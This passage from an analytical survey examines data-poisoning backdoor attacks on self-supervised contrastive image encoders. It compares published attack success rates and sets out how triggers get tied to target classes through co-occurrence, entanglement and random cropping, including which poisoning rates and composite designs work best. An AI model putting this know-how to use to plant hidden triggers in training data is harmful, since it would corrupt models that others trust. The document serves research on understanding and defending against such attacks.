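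A supervised attacker can also poison pictures of anything, because they all get the same false label. Without labels, the attacker needs many pictures of a single class. If the same patch appears on geese, laptops and ambulances, it gives the encoder no information about which of them is in the picture. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the manual work of collecting pictures from one class as a drawback of the attack by Saha and colleagues.

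Augmentations damage the trigger. If two independent random crops each have a 50% chance of keeping it, both views contain it only a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues ran Saha and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 and got success rates of 33% to 53%. When they confined the trigger patch to a part of the image that crops often remove, the rates fell to about 11%, close to chance. Blurring can also weaken a trigger. Chen, Gui and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' own attack, which uses a faint pattern across the whole image, on SimCLR with CIFAR-10. Its success rate was 22%, but rose to 81% when they left blurring out of the victim's augmentations.

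Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out another problem in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*: contrastive training pushes different images apart. Two poisoned pictures of geese are different images, so the loss penalises their similarity, including the part that comes from the trigger. The effect is easiest to see in MoCo v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of embeddings from recent images to use as non-matches. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, the queue held 65,536 embeddings. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 330 of them would come from poisoned images, and each new poisoned view is pushed away from all of these. Clean pictures of geese are also pushed apart and still end up near each other, so this should weaken the association between the trigger and geese without preventing it.

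Finally, an attacker who can only contribute data can't observe training. The BadEncoder attacker can watch the loss and keep training until triggered images have the right embeddings. Someone who posts pictures on the web doesn't know the victim's network or augmentations and can't correct a weak result, and the scraper may collect only some of the pictures. They can't tell whether the attack worked until they can try the trigger on a finished classifier.

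### Does the lack of inspection make up for this?

Saha and colleagues nevertheless believe that backdoor attacks could be even more effective in self-supervised learning than in supervised learning, because hardly anyone looks through unlabelled data. Labelling incidentally helps the defender, because the labeller sees every picture. Anyone who checks will notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but an unlabelled picture of a goose with a small patch on it has no wrong label to notice.

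This is a good argument that poisoned images will get into the dataset and stay there, but they may still have little effect, because lax inspection doesn't replace the missing term in the loss. The number of images the attacker needs also matters. A poisoning rate of 0.5% means about 650 pictures in ImageNet-100 but five million in a collection of a billion, such as the one behind SEER. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred might be enough in a large dataset with many pictures of the target class, but they didn't test this at anything close to web scale.

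### The first test on images alone

Saha and colleagues published the first study of backdoors in self-supervised learning from images alone, and several of their experiments bear on these obstacles. They used ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images. For each experiment, they picked a target class and a trigger at random and added the trigger to half of the training images in that class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They did this for ten pairs of class and trigger, with target classes including "Rottweiler" and "American lobster".

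Saha and colleagues trained encoders with six methods. MoCo v2 and BYOL pull two views of an image together. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling an image towards the nearest neighbours of its other view. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that learn by solving puzzles, and the masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. For the first five methods, they then used linear evaluation, with clean labelled images amounting to 1% of the training set. Linear evaluation worked poorly with MAE even without an attack, so they instead adjusted the whole network on the labelled images (fine-tuning).

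The table gives the average number of false positives among the 4,950 triggered test images from other classes, where chance is about 50.

| Method | What training rewards | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Share of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Agreement between views, difference from other images | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | Agreement between views | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
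| MSF | Agreement between views and with near neighbours | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | Finding the order of shuffled tiles | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | Finding the angle of a rotated image | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of an image | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |

These obstacles don't prevent a targeted backdoor, but with MoCo v2 more than 90% of triggered images are still not classified as the target class. A better downstream classifier doesn't protect against the backdoor. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifier on 10% of the labels instead of 1%, false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF.

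When the embeddings from MoCo v2 were projected onto a plane, the triggered images were scattered among all the classes if the encoder was clean, but lay close to the target class if it was poisoned. An attacker without labels has to work indirectly, by getting the encoder to place triggered images near the target class, and here that worked for at least some of the images.

Results for individual target classes differed greatly from the averages. With BYOL, the number of false positives ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask", or from 6% to 74% of the images. "Tabby cat" was the most successful target with MoCo v2, at 1,480 false positives, but one of the least successful with MSF, at 35. An attacker who prepared one such attack would have had little idea how well it would work. Each class had its own trigger, so the results don't show how much of the variation came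 from the class and how much from the trigger.

Saha and colleagues suspect that Jigsaw and RotNet resist the attack because they don't pull two views of an image together. But these two methods also produce much weaker encoders, with about 20% accuracy on clean images, compared with 50% to 60% for the three methods that the attack affected. It is hard to make a trigger move images into a target class when the encoder barely separates the classes. The poisoned RotNet encoder also seems to have responded to the trigger. With 10% of the labels, the trigger lowered a clean RotNet model's accuracy from 40% to 35% and a poisoned one's from 41% to 27%, though hardly any of the errors fell in the target class.

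MAE is a better test, because its accuracy on clean images was 64%. But Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that MAE differed from the others in its network design and in the use of fine-tuning, and either might explain its low count. In their own experiments, they poisoned MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo v2, using the same network design as for MAE. They counted 1,709 false positives with a frozen encoder and 686 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly weakens the attack, but 686 is still far above MAE's 82, so the way MAE learns probably accounts for part of its resistance too.

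### Fewer poisoned images, mixed classes and a single view

Saha and colleagues used MoCo v2 for their remaining tests. Doubling the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 1% raised false positives from 461 to 1,683, or 34% of the images. At 1%, every training image of the target class carried the trigger, so the encoder never saw the class without it, which may have mattered as much as the number of poisoned images. At 0.05%, or roughly 60 images, the number of false positives was almost the same as for a clean encoder.

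To test mixed classes, they added a trigger to a random 5% of the training images, about 6,500. They aimed only to lower the model's accuracy on triggered images, which fell to 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean model. Most of the drop came from one of the five triggers they tried, which lowered accuracy by 16 points. The other four lowered it by about two points on average.

Saha and colleagues describe this loss as much smaller than the one from the targeted attack. That is true at a 1% poisoning rate, where the targeted attack caused a 15-point loss. At 0.5%, it caused a 4.5-point loss, about the same as the random attack, but it needed only a tenth as many poisoned images and sent many of the errors to a class the attacker had chosen. The result supports the view that a trigger on images from mixed classes gives the encoder little to learn from.

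The attack does not seem to depend on training steps in which a crop removes the trigger from one view and leaves it in the other, so that the encoder has to match a view of the trigger with a view of, say, a goose. Saha and colleagues tested this by changing the training program so that one view came from the poisoned image and the other from the clean original. If the attack depended on such steps, it should have worked at least as well as before, but false positives fell from 461 to 52, against 23 for a clean encoder. To help the encoder learn the trigger's appearance, they also poisoned random images, with the trigger available to both views, and the count was still only 47.

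The researchers hypothesize that the patch is an easy cue for matching an image's two views because it looks much the same in both, and that the encoder learns to associate the patch with the target class because it appears only in that class's images. Later researchers have proposed other explanations for how the encoder learns the trigger. Whatever the explanation, the experiment suggests that this attack gains little from a poisoned image when augmentation removes the trigger from one of the views.

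Saha and colleagues also attacked an encoder trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. They added the trigger to every training image of a Rottweiler, poisoning 0.1% of the dataset. Out of 49,950 triggered images from other classes, false positives rose from 52 with a clean encoder to 1,013 with the poisoned one. That is only 2%, but chance is 0.1%, compared with 1% on ImageNet-100. The increase is about nineteenfold, close to the eighteenfold increase for the same class and trigger on ImageNet-100.

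The count also understates the effect, because many triggered images were classified as other breeds of dog. The top five classes were Doberman, Staffordshire bull terrier, schipperke, Entlebucher and Rottweiler. Another run spread the same number of poisoned images over ten kinds of cat, and five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats. An attacker with only rough control over embeddings may move images into the right region without getting them classified as the target. The dog result comes from a single target class and trigger, though, and the ten-pair results show how much the outcome can vary between pairs.

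### Conflicting success rates

Later papers disagree widely about how well this attack works. Li and colleagues put its success at 2% or less on ImageNet-100, which conflicts with both the averages of 9% to 29% that Saha and colleagues reported for the three vulnerable methods and Li and colleagues' own measurements of 5.5% to 10.2%. The 2% figure might come from the experiment on the full ImageNet dataset, where 1,013 out of 49,950 is 2.0%, but Li and colleagues don't show a calculation. Zhang and colleagues convert the original counts to a success rate of "less than 10%", which is right for MoCo v2 but wrong for BYOL and MSF.

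Several groups have rerun the attack on versions of ImageNet-100. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the original figures in the first row.

| Study | Poisoning rate | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | 9.3 | 29.1 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 1% | – | 7.6 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5% | 5.5 | – | – | – |
| Tejankar and colleagues | 0.5% | 14.2 | 42.0 | – | – |
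| Sun and colleagues | 1% | – | 13.9 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | 0.5% | 50.9 | 70.2 | 33.9 | 51.2 |

Dai and colleagues found success rates near chance with all four methods, so published success rates for the same attack on BYOL, with nominally the same dataset, range from about 1% to 70%.

The choice of target helps explain this, but differences in the poisoning rate don't, since two of the studies with the lowest figures used the higher rate. Saha and colleagues got anything from 6% to 74% with BYOL, depending on the class and trigger, and every BYOL figure in the table falls within that range. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each based their figures on a single target class, so a low result could come from an unlucky choice of class. Li and colleagues also shrank the images to 64 pixels a side, which may have made a patch harder to learn.

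Other differences are harder to explain. Tejankar and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, used the same ten pairs of class and trigger, yet their averages are about one and a half times as high. Chen, Gui and colleagues report 51% for MoCo v2, well above the 30% that Saha and colleagues got with their most successful pair. The clean MoCo v2 model that Chen, Gui and colleagues trained was also more accurate, at 68%, compared with 50% in the original study, or 62% when that study used 10% of the labels. Better encoders and classifiers may make the attack stronger, as the original results with 10% of the labels suggest, but the extra labels raised the success rate for MoCo v2 by only three points.

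## How can poisoned images tie a trigger to a class that training never names?

Contrastive learning rewards agreement between two views of the same image, and an attacker who controls only the data has to exploit that reward. Researchers have published three explanations of how it can move triggered images towards a target class. The first is that the trigger co-occurs with only one kind of image. The second is that training entangles the trigger with the rest of the image's content. The third depends on random crops showing different parts of the same image.

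### Co-occurrence

The simplest hypothesis, from Saha and colleagues, is that the patch is an easy cue that appears only on geese, so the encoder comes to associate the two. It would learn the patch as part of the setting in which geese occur, as it might learn water. At test time, the patch alone would then suggest a goose, even on a picture of a laptop.

An encoder could record "goose" and "patch" separately, in different parts of the embedding. Nothing would then lead a downstream classifier trained on clean images to mistake the patch for a goose. For the backdoor to work, training has to make the encoder represent the patch and the goose similarly.

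### Entanglement

Li and colleagues propose a way for this to happen. Their attack, CTRL, also adds a trigger only to pictures of the target class, but the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, so a crop cannot remove it. Their analysis assumes that the encoder $f$ mixes the contents of a picture linearly. If $x$ is a clean picture of the target class, $r$ is the trigger and $x_*$ is the poisoned picture, then

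$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. Training compares two views of the poisoned picture. With a plus sign for the second view, their similarity, $f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+)$, is a weighted sum of three terms. For a target class of "goose", they are:

| Term | Weight | What the weight multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goose–goose | $(1-\alpha)^2$ | $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ |
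| Trigger–trigger | $\alpha^2$ | $f(r)^\top f(r^+)$ |
| Goose–trigger | $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | $f(x)^\top f(r^+)$ plus $f(r)^\top f(x^+)$ |

The symbol $\top$ marks the dot product of two embeddings, which equals their cosine similarity when both have length 1. Training increases the whole sum, and it can raise the goose–trigger term only by making the trigger's embedding more like the goose's.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3. The goose–goose term then has a weight of 0.49, the trigger–trigger term 0.09, and the two goose–trigger products together 0.42. If the goose and the trigger each match themselves perfectly but their embeddings are at right angles to each other, the similarity is 0.58. The similarity reaches 1 only if the goose and the trigger have the same embedding.

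Li and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They assume that a well-trained encoder gives two views of any picture a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small, and that augmentation leaves the trigger's embedding unchanged. Neither of the first two products can exceed 1, so the goose–trigger term has to supply the rest. This gives

$$f(x)^\top f(r) \geq 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

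Now put the trigger on a picture $\tilde{x}$ from another class, such as a laptop. The embedding is $1-\alpha$ parts laptop and $\alpha$ parts trigger. Embeddings of unrelated pictures are at right angles on average, by another of their assumptions, so the laptop part adds nothing to the similarity with a goose. The trigger part adds $\alpha$ times the similarity between trigger and goose. On average, therefore,

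$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the bound takes these values:

| Trigger's share of the embedding, $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed similarity to the target class | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

When $\alpha$ is low, the trigger makes up too little of the laptop's embedding to move it. When $\alpha$ is high, the trigger leaves little of the goose in the poisoned training pictures. Their two views already match because both contain the trigger, and the weight of the goose–trigger products, $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, drops from 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.095 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Training then gains little by bringing the trigger closer to geese.

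The actual similarity could stay high even when its lower bound falls, so Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly on CIFAR-10. They took 800 clean images from each class and made ten augmented copies of each. They added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all the classes, found the 100 copies nearest to each one in the embedding space, and calculated what share came from the target class. As they made the trigger stronger in both training and testing, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell gradually back to 0.

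The attack success rate followed the same path with a delay. Li and colleagues suggest that this delay arises because a downstream classifier gives each class a whole region of the embedding space, so triggered images must move some way from the target class before predictions change. In a supervised attack, by contrast, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. Supervised attacks can work without entanglement. When Li and colleagues trained a supervised network on data with the same kind of trigger, it assigned every triggered image to the target class, even though those images clustered well apart from the real members of the class.

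These measurements are better evidence than the theorem, because the mixing assumption already contains much of the conclusion. A mixture of two different embeddings of length 1 is shorter than 1. If the goose, the trigger and the poisoned picture all have embeddings of length 1, the mixing equation can hold exactly only when the goose and the trigger have the same embedding, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. If lengths can vary, the encoder could satisfy a loss based on cosine similarity without any entanglement. In the example with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and the goose at right angles to the trigger, the mixture has a length of 0.76, but two identical copies of it still have a cosine similarity of 1. Li and colleagues say that linear mixing holds only approximately.

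They also speculate that the backdoor exploits a strength of self-supervised learning. Earlier research had found that training without labels can make a model more robust to small changes in its input, probably because altered views of a picture get similar embeddings. The same property would give poisoned pictures and clean ones from the target class similar embeddings.

### How well CTRL works

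The table gives CTRL's attack success rates in percent, with 1% of the training data poisoned. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10, so chance is 10% in the first row and 1% in the others.

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

The abstract reports a success rate of at least 99%, which is higher than any of these figures. That rate comes from a CIFAR-10 test with SimCLR in which Li and colleagues left the poisoned training images unchanged and made the trigger stronger at test time. The success rate rose from 36%, when the training and test triggers were equally strong, to 99% at the strongest test setting. In another experiment, apparently also with equal strengths, the rate was 67%. The figures in the table also come from tests with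 a stronger trigger than the one used in training. An attacker who controls the input can strengthen the trigger this way without affecting clean accuracy, but a stronger trigger is easier to notice.

The success rate also depends on the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, success was close to 50% when the poisoning rate was 0.5%, and about 61 percentage points lower at 0.1% than at 1%.

When Sun and colleagues reran CTRL at a 1% poisoning rate, its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 24% to 35%. They attribute the gap from the original study to better training, since their encoders reached about 90% clean accuracy, compared with about 80% in the original. But their ImageNet-100 results don't fit this explanation. Their encoders were far more accurate there too, at 71% to 77% compared with 40% to 46%, yet CTRL's success rate was slightly higher than in the original study, at 36%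 to 47%.

Blurring makes a bigger difference. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues included it among the victim's usual augmentations. When Sun and colleagues added it on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, CTRL's success rate fell from 36% to 1%, which is chance. Chen, Gui and colleagues used blurring and never got more than 5% on that dataset. These results fit the entanglement account, which requires a trigger that survives augmentation. CTRL's success rates therefore apply to victims who leave out blurring, which SimCLR has included from the start.

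### Two crops of one picture

Random cropping can build the association in a different way. If a picture contains two unrelated things, one crop may contain the first and another crop the second. The training program treats the crops as matching views, so the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to things that don't look alike.

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) bases an attack on this idea. The attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor because it uses no trigger. The attacker picks one clean photograph, say of a stop sign, and wants a future classifier to call it a speed-limit sign. The poisoned images combine that photograph with reference images from the target class.

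Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's task as two nested problems. The outer problem is to choose poisoned data that will make the final encoder give the photograph and the reference images similar embeddings. The inner problem is the victim's own training, which produces that encoder. Solving the two together would require knowing how each change in the data alters the trained network, and the attacker knows neither the loss nor the clean data. The composites avoid this difficulty because training the encoder to give their crops similar embeddings also approximately solves the attacker's problem.

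The experiments poisoned 1% of the pre-training data, used 50 reference images, and ran ten trials for each combination of datasets, with one target photograph per trial. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials on STL10, 90% on face-mask detection, and 50% on satellite images. With encoders pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, the success rates were 70%, 100% and 40%, respectively. The mask task has only two classes, so any misclassification of the photograph counts as a success.

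They also measured how similar the target photograph's embedding was to those of the reference images. With CIFAR-10 and STL10, the average cosine similarity was 0.18 for a clean encoder and 0.69 for a poisoned one. Similar embeddings didn't guarantee success, though. In a test with nine trials for each target class, the attack succeeded every time for most classes, but only 56% of the time for "monkey" and 11% for "dog". Even on clean images, the downstream classifier was right about those two classes only about half the time. As with BadEncoder, a photograph whose embedding is close to a dog's gets the label "dog" only if the classifier recognises the dog.

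### Adding a trigger to the composite

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to a backdoor attack called CorruptEncoder. Each poisoned image combines the trigger and an object from the target class with an unrelated picture. If one crop of the image shows only the object and the other shows the trigger but not the object, training makes the trigger's embedding more like the object's.

CorruptEncoder argues that earlier attacks tied the trigger only weakly to the target class because both views of a poisoned image came from a single picture of that class. It also criticises PoisonedEncoder for using whole reference images. When there are only a few of these, the same backgrounds recur, and the encoder may tie the trigger to the background instead of the object. CorruptEncoder therefore cuts out the object and varies the background.

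Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks on MoCo v2 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 650 images. They trained the encoders on ImageNet100-A, their version of ImageNet-100. ImageNet100-B contains 100 other classes, and the remaining two datasets contain pet breeds and kinds of flowers. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three trials, for one target class per dataset.

| Attack | ImageNet100-A | ImageNet100-B | Pets | Flowers |
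|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Saha and colleagues | 5.5 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 1 |
| CTRL | 28.8 | 20.5 | 35.4 | 18 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7 | 53.2 | 45.8 | 44.4 |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 89 |

The two composite attacks had only three reference images, while the other two attacks had 650. In the ImageNet100-A experiments, pre-training and the downstream task used the same dataset.

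Zhang and colleagues adapted the "PoisonedEncoder" in this table by adding the trigger patch. Li and colleagues also tested PoisonedEncoder as a backdoor attack, and it succeeded about 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100, which are chance levels. They explain that the method targets specific inputs and can't generalise to every input with a trigger. The 77% and the 1% therefore seem to come from two different attacks with the same name. Even the adapted version was erratic, succeeding only 7% of the time with "Rottweiler" as the target class on ImageNet100-B, compared with 91% for CorruptEncoder.

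The best evidence for the cropping account comes from changing the victim's augmentations. On ImageNet100-B, CorruptEncoder's success rate was 89.9% with the usual augmentations, 69.3% with random cropping alone, and 2% with every augmentation except cropping. Removing cropping also reduced clean accuracy from 61% to 31%, so a weaker encoder might explain part of the drop. But clean accuracy was also low with cropping alone, at 45%, and the attack still usually succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability that two crops separate the object from the trigger, and the success rate peaked for the composites where this probability was highest.

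Training the encoder to make two crops agree moves the trigger's embedding towards the object's, but it may also move the object's embedding towards the trigger's and away from the rest of its class. The downstream classifier may then misclassify the object. A second version of the attack, CorruptEncoder+, counters this by using some of the poisoned images to pull the object's embedding towards those of other pictures of its class. On ImageNet100-B, this raised the attack's success rate from 89.9% to 97.8% with the same total number of poisoned images.

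Two other studies got much lower figures than these. Dai and colleagues found that both CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, and Chen, Gui and colleagues measured 20% to 55% for CorruptEncoder+ on ImageNet-100.

### Suppressing the rest of the picture

Chen, Gui and colleagues argue that a strong attack must make the encoder disregard everything in a picture except the trigger, and that all these attacks omit this step. A triggered picture of a panda still contains a panda, which may dominate the embedding even if the encoder has linked the trigger to the target class. They call their attack Noisy Alignment because it aligns the target class with triggered pictures full of irrelevant content, or noise. Each composite combines a reference image with an unrelated picture that carries the trigger. The unrelated content varies between composites, so only the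 trigger consistently predicts what the other crop will show.

They support this with some geometry. Let $u$ be the embedding of a reference image, with length 1, and $v$ the embedding of a triggered picture. We can split $v$ into a part that points along $u$, with length $a$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. When $a$ is positive, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

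where $\|v_\perp\|$ is the length of the remainder. If $a$ is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises it to 0.83 without any change in $a$. Chen, Gui and colleagues conclude that their objective does two jobs, strengthening the part along $u$ and compressing the rest.

The two jobs are less distinct than this suggests. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so only the ratio of $a$ to the remainder matters. If $v$ also has length 1, then $a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2 = 1$, and increasing one shrinks the other. Any attack that brings triggered pictures closer to the target class therefore compresses the remainder relative to $a$. The more important difference is that the poisoned data shows the trigger on many kinds of unrelated pictures, as it will appear at test time. In the experiments, the embeddings of triggered images did lose much of their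 variation at right angles to the reference direction during training.

The table compares the success rates, in percent, that Chen, Gui and colleagues measured on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
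| Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |

Noisy Alignment does best with all four methods, though its lead over the simple patch attack on BYOL is only about one point. On CIFAR-10, it reached 72.6% to 85.6%. Chen, Gui and colleagues give the poisoning rate for CIFAR-10 as 0.5% too, but they report using about 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5% of its 50,000 training images. If the count is right, the attacker poisoned ten times as many images as the stated rate implies.

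Noisy Alignment's advantage over CorruptEncoder+ may come partly from using more reference images, so it doesn't by itself prove that suppressing other content helps. Noisy Alignment used about 650 reference images, as many as its poisoned images, while CorruptEncoder+ used the small set its designers supplied. In tests on CIFAR-10, adding reference images made Noisy Alignment more successful up to a point.

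This attack depends on cropping, as the other composite attacks do. When the victim allowed only crops that kept at least 80% of a picture, both crops showed most of the composite, and the success rate fell from 82% to 0.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 66% to 43%.

### A trigger learned against a simulated victim

BLTO, an attack by Sun and colleagues, chooses its trigger by simulating a victim who trains an encoder on poisoned data. It adjusts the trigger until triggered images stay close to the target class throughout that training. Because the simulation includes cropping, blurring and pushing different images apart, a trigger that survives it has a good chance of surviving real training.

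Simulating how the encoder reacts to the poison raised the attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10, when the real victim trained with SimSiam, the full attack had a success rate of 85%, compared with 17% for a trigger learned without the simulation. With SimCLR the drop was smaller, from 91% to 72%. A trigger that had not been learned at all had a success rate between 12% and 13%, barely above chance.

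The learned trigger covers the whole picture and changes with its content. In one example, where the target class is the nautilus, a shellfish, the trigger has tentacle-like shapes. Sun and colleagues think that varying the trigger protects it from the part of contrastive training that pushes different images apart, because the poisoned images do not share one fixed pattern. They tracked poisoned images during training and found that BLTO's stayed closer together than those of Saha and colleagues or CTRL, and that two views of the same image agreed more.

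An experiment with SimCLR's temperature fits this explanation. At a low temperature, SimCLR pushes each image away mainly from its nearest non-matches, which for a poisoned image are likely to be other poisoned images. BLTO's success rate fell from 82% at a temperature of 0.8 to 27% at 0.5, 12% at 0.2 and 10% at 0.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. None of these rates matches the 91% success rate that Sun and colleagues report for SimCLR in their main results.

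In those main results, which used a poisoning rate of 1%, success rates across SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam were 84.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10, 86.2% to 92.1% on CIFAR-100 and 96.5% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. Each dataset had only one target class. Blurring, which defeated CTRL, did not lower the success rate on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, which was 98.6% without blurring and 99.1% with it.

This success may not come entirely from a backdoor. Chen, Gui and colleagues applied BLTO's trigger to encoders that had never seen poisoned data, and on CIFAR-10, 80% to 90% of the triggered images still ended up in the target class. A trigger that works on a clean model is an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. They correct for this, apparently by subtracting the clean encoder's rate from the poisoned one's. On CIFAR-10, the correction leaves only 9 to 18 points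 of BLTO's 99% success rate. On ImageNet-100, it lowers success rates from 32–78% to 23–47%.

Sun and colleagues report a control success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 for encoders without a backdoor, but they don't say which trigger they used. Their results with MoCo include a success rate of 90.9% for an encoder with no backdoor, which would support the criticism. However, that figure and several others beside it also appear in their tables on batch size, so it may be a copying error. The temperature experiment is evidence against the criticism. At the lowest temperature, even a poisoned encoder assigned only 10% of triggered images to the target class, so the trigger can't fool every encoder by itself. A BLTO success rate is hard to interpret without a clean encoder trained in the same way and tested with the same trigger.

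### Do the explanations conflict?

The cropping account seems to conflict with an experiment by Saha and colleagues, in which a trigger shown in only one view of an otherwise identical image had little effect. If training associates whatever appears in two matching views, then matching a goose with a patch to a goose without one should associate the patch with geese. The composite attacks depend on the trigger being in one view and the target object in the other, yet they work much better.

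The difference probably comes from what else the triggered view contains. In the one-view experiment, both views show the goose, so the encoder can use it to match them. The patch only makes the views less alike, so training rewards the encoder for ignoring it, just as random colour changes teach it to ignore colour. In a composite, the crop with the trigger contains no goose, so an encoder that ignored the trigger would lose the only consistent clue that the other crop shows one.

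CTRL's decomposition has more trouble with the one-view result. If only one view carries the trigger, the similarity becomes

$$f(x_*)^\top f(x^+) = (1-\alpha) f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha f(r)^\top f(x^+)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the goose–trigger product has a weight of 0.3 when only one view carries the trigger and 0.42 when both do. The formula predicts a somewhat weaker attack in the one-view case, but the attack almost disappeared. The formula treats $\alpha$ as fixed, whereas the encoder learns how much weight to give the trigger. Reducing $\alpha$ to zero makes the views match better if only one has the trigger, while a high $\alpha$ helps the encoder tell the matching view from thousands of others if both have it. So the entanglement account seems to need part of the co-occurrence account, in which the encoder first learns the trigger because it is an easy cue. Saha and colleagues ran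 this experiment only with their own patch and MoCo v2, so it isn't a direct test of CTRL's pattern.

Co-occurrence and entanglement are compatible because they describe the same kind of poisoned data, one by what appears together and the other by what happens to the embeddings. Composites also satisfy the co-occurrence condition if we apply it to whole pictures instead of single views, since the trigger always appears in the same picture as something from the target class.

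The accounts differ on what a stronger trigger should do. Under entanglement, a trigger that is too strong crowds out the target class in the training pictures, and CTRL's success rate did eventually fall to zero as its trigger got stronger. In a composite, the trigger and the object can occupy separate crops, so a prominent trigger shouldn't crowd out the object. Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate stayed high once the trigger had passed a certain size. The comparison is only suggestive, because one test enlarged a patch and the other intensified a faint pattern.

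None of the three accounts predicts which attack will do best against a given victim. Under the cropping account, CorruptEncoder+ should beat a simple patch placed on pictures of the target class. In tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues, it beat the patch with MoCo v2 and SimCLR, which push different images apart, but did much worse than the patch with BYOL and SimSiam, which don't.

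## What access and knowledge does the attacker need?

Of the main image attacks, only BadEncoder requires control of training. The others need less access (what the attacker can change), but they can still require a lot of knowledge (what the attacker knows or holds beforehand). For example, the attacker may need several hundred pictures of geese, or need to know that someone will later build a classifier with a class for geese.

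The table compares these assumptions. The entries for BLTO and Noisy Alignment partly follow the description by Dai and colleagues.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Pictures of the target class | Downstream task | Victim's training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack of Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | About 650 | Must include the target class | Unknown |
| PoisonedEncoder (no trigger) | 1% | 50 | Chosen in advance | Unknown |
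| CTRL | 1% | 500 on CIFAR-10 | Must include the target class | Unknown |
| CorruptEncoder | 0.5% | 3 | Chosen in advance | Unknown |
| BLTO | 1% | A labelled subset | Must include the target class | Simulated by the attacker |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.5% | About 650 on ImageNet-100 | Must include the target class | Unknown |
| No-label attack of Wang and colleagues | 6% or 0.6% | None | No target class | Unknown |

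Several of these attacks put all the poison in one class, so a low poisoning rate can mean altering much of that class. If a dataset has *C* classes of equal size, poisoning a share *p* of the dataset means altering a share *pC* of the class. In the main experiments of Saha and colleagues, a rate of 0.5% was half the class. CTRL's 1% is a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10 but an entire class on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, although Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has "a small set of target-class inputs". An attacker who posts new pictures instead of altering existing ones needs just as many, and the clean pictures of the class stay in the dataset.

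The rates also include only pictures that reach the dataset. If a scraper picks up one in ten of the attacker's pictures, the attacker has to post 6,500 pictures of geese to get 650 into the dataset.

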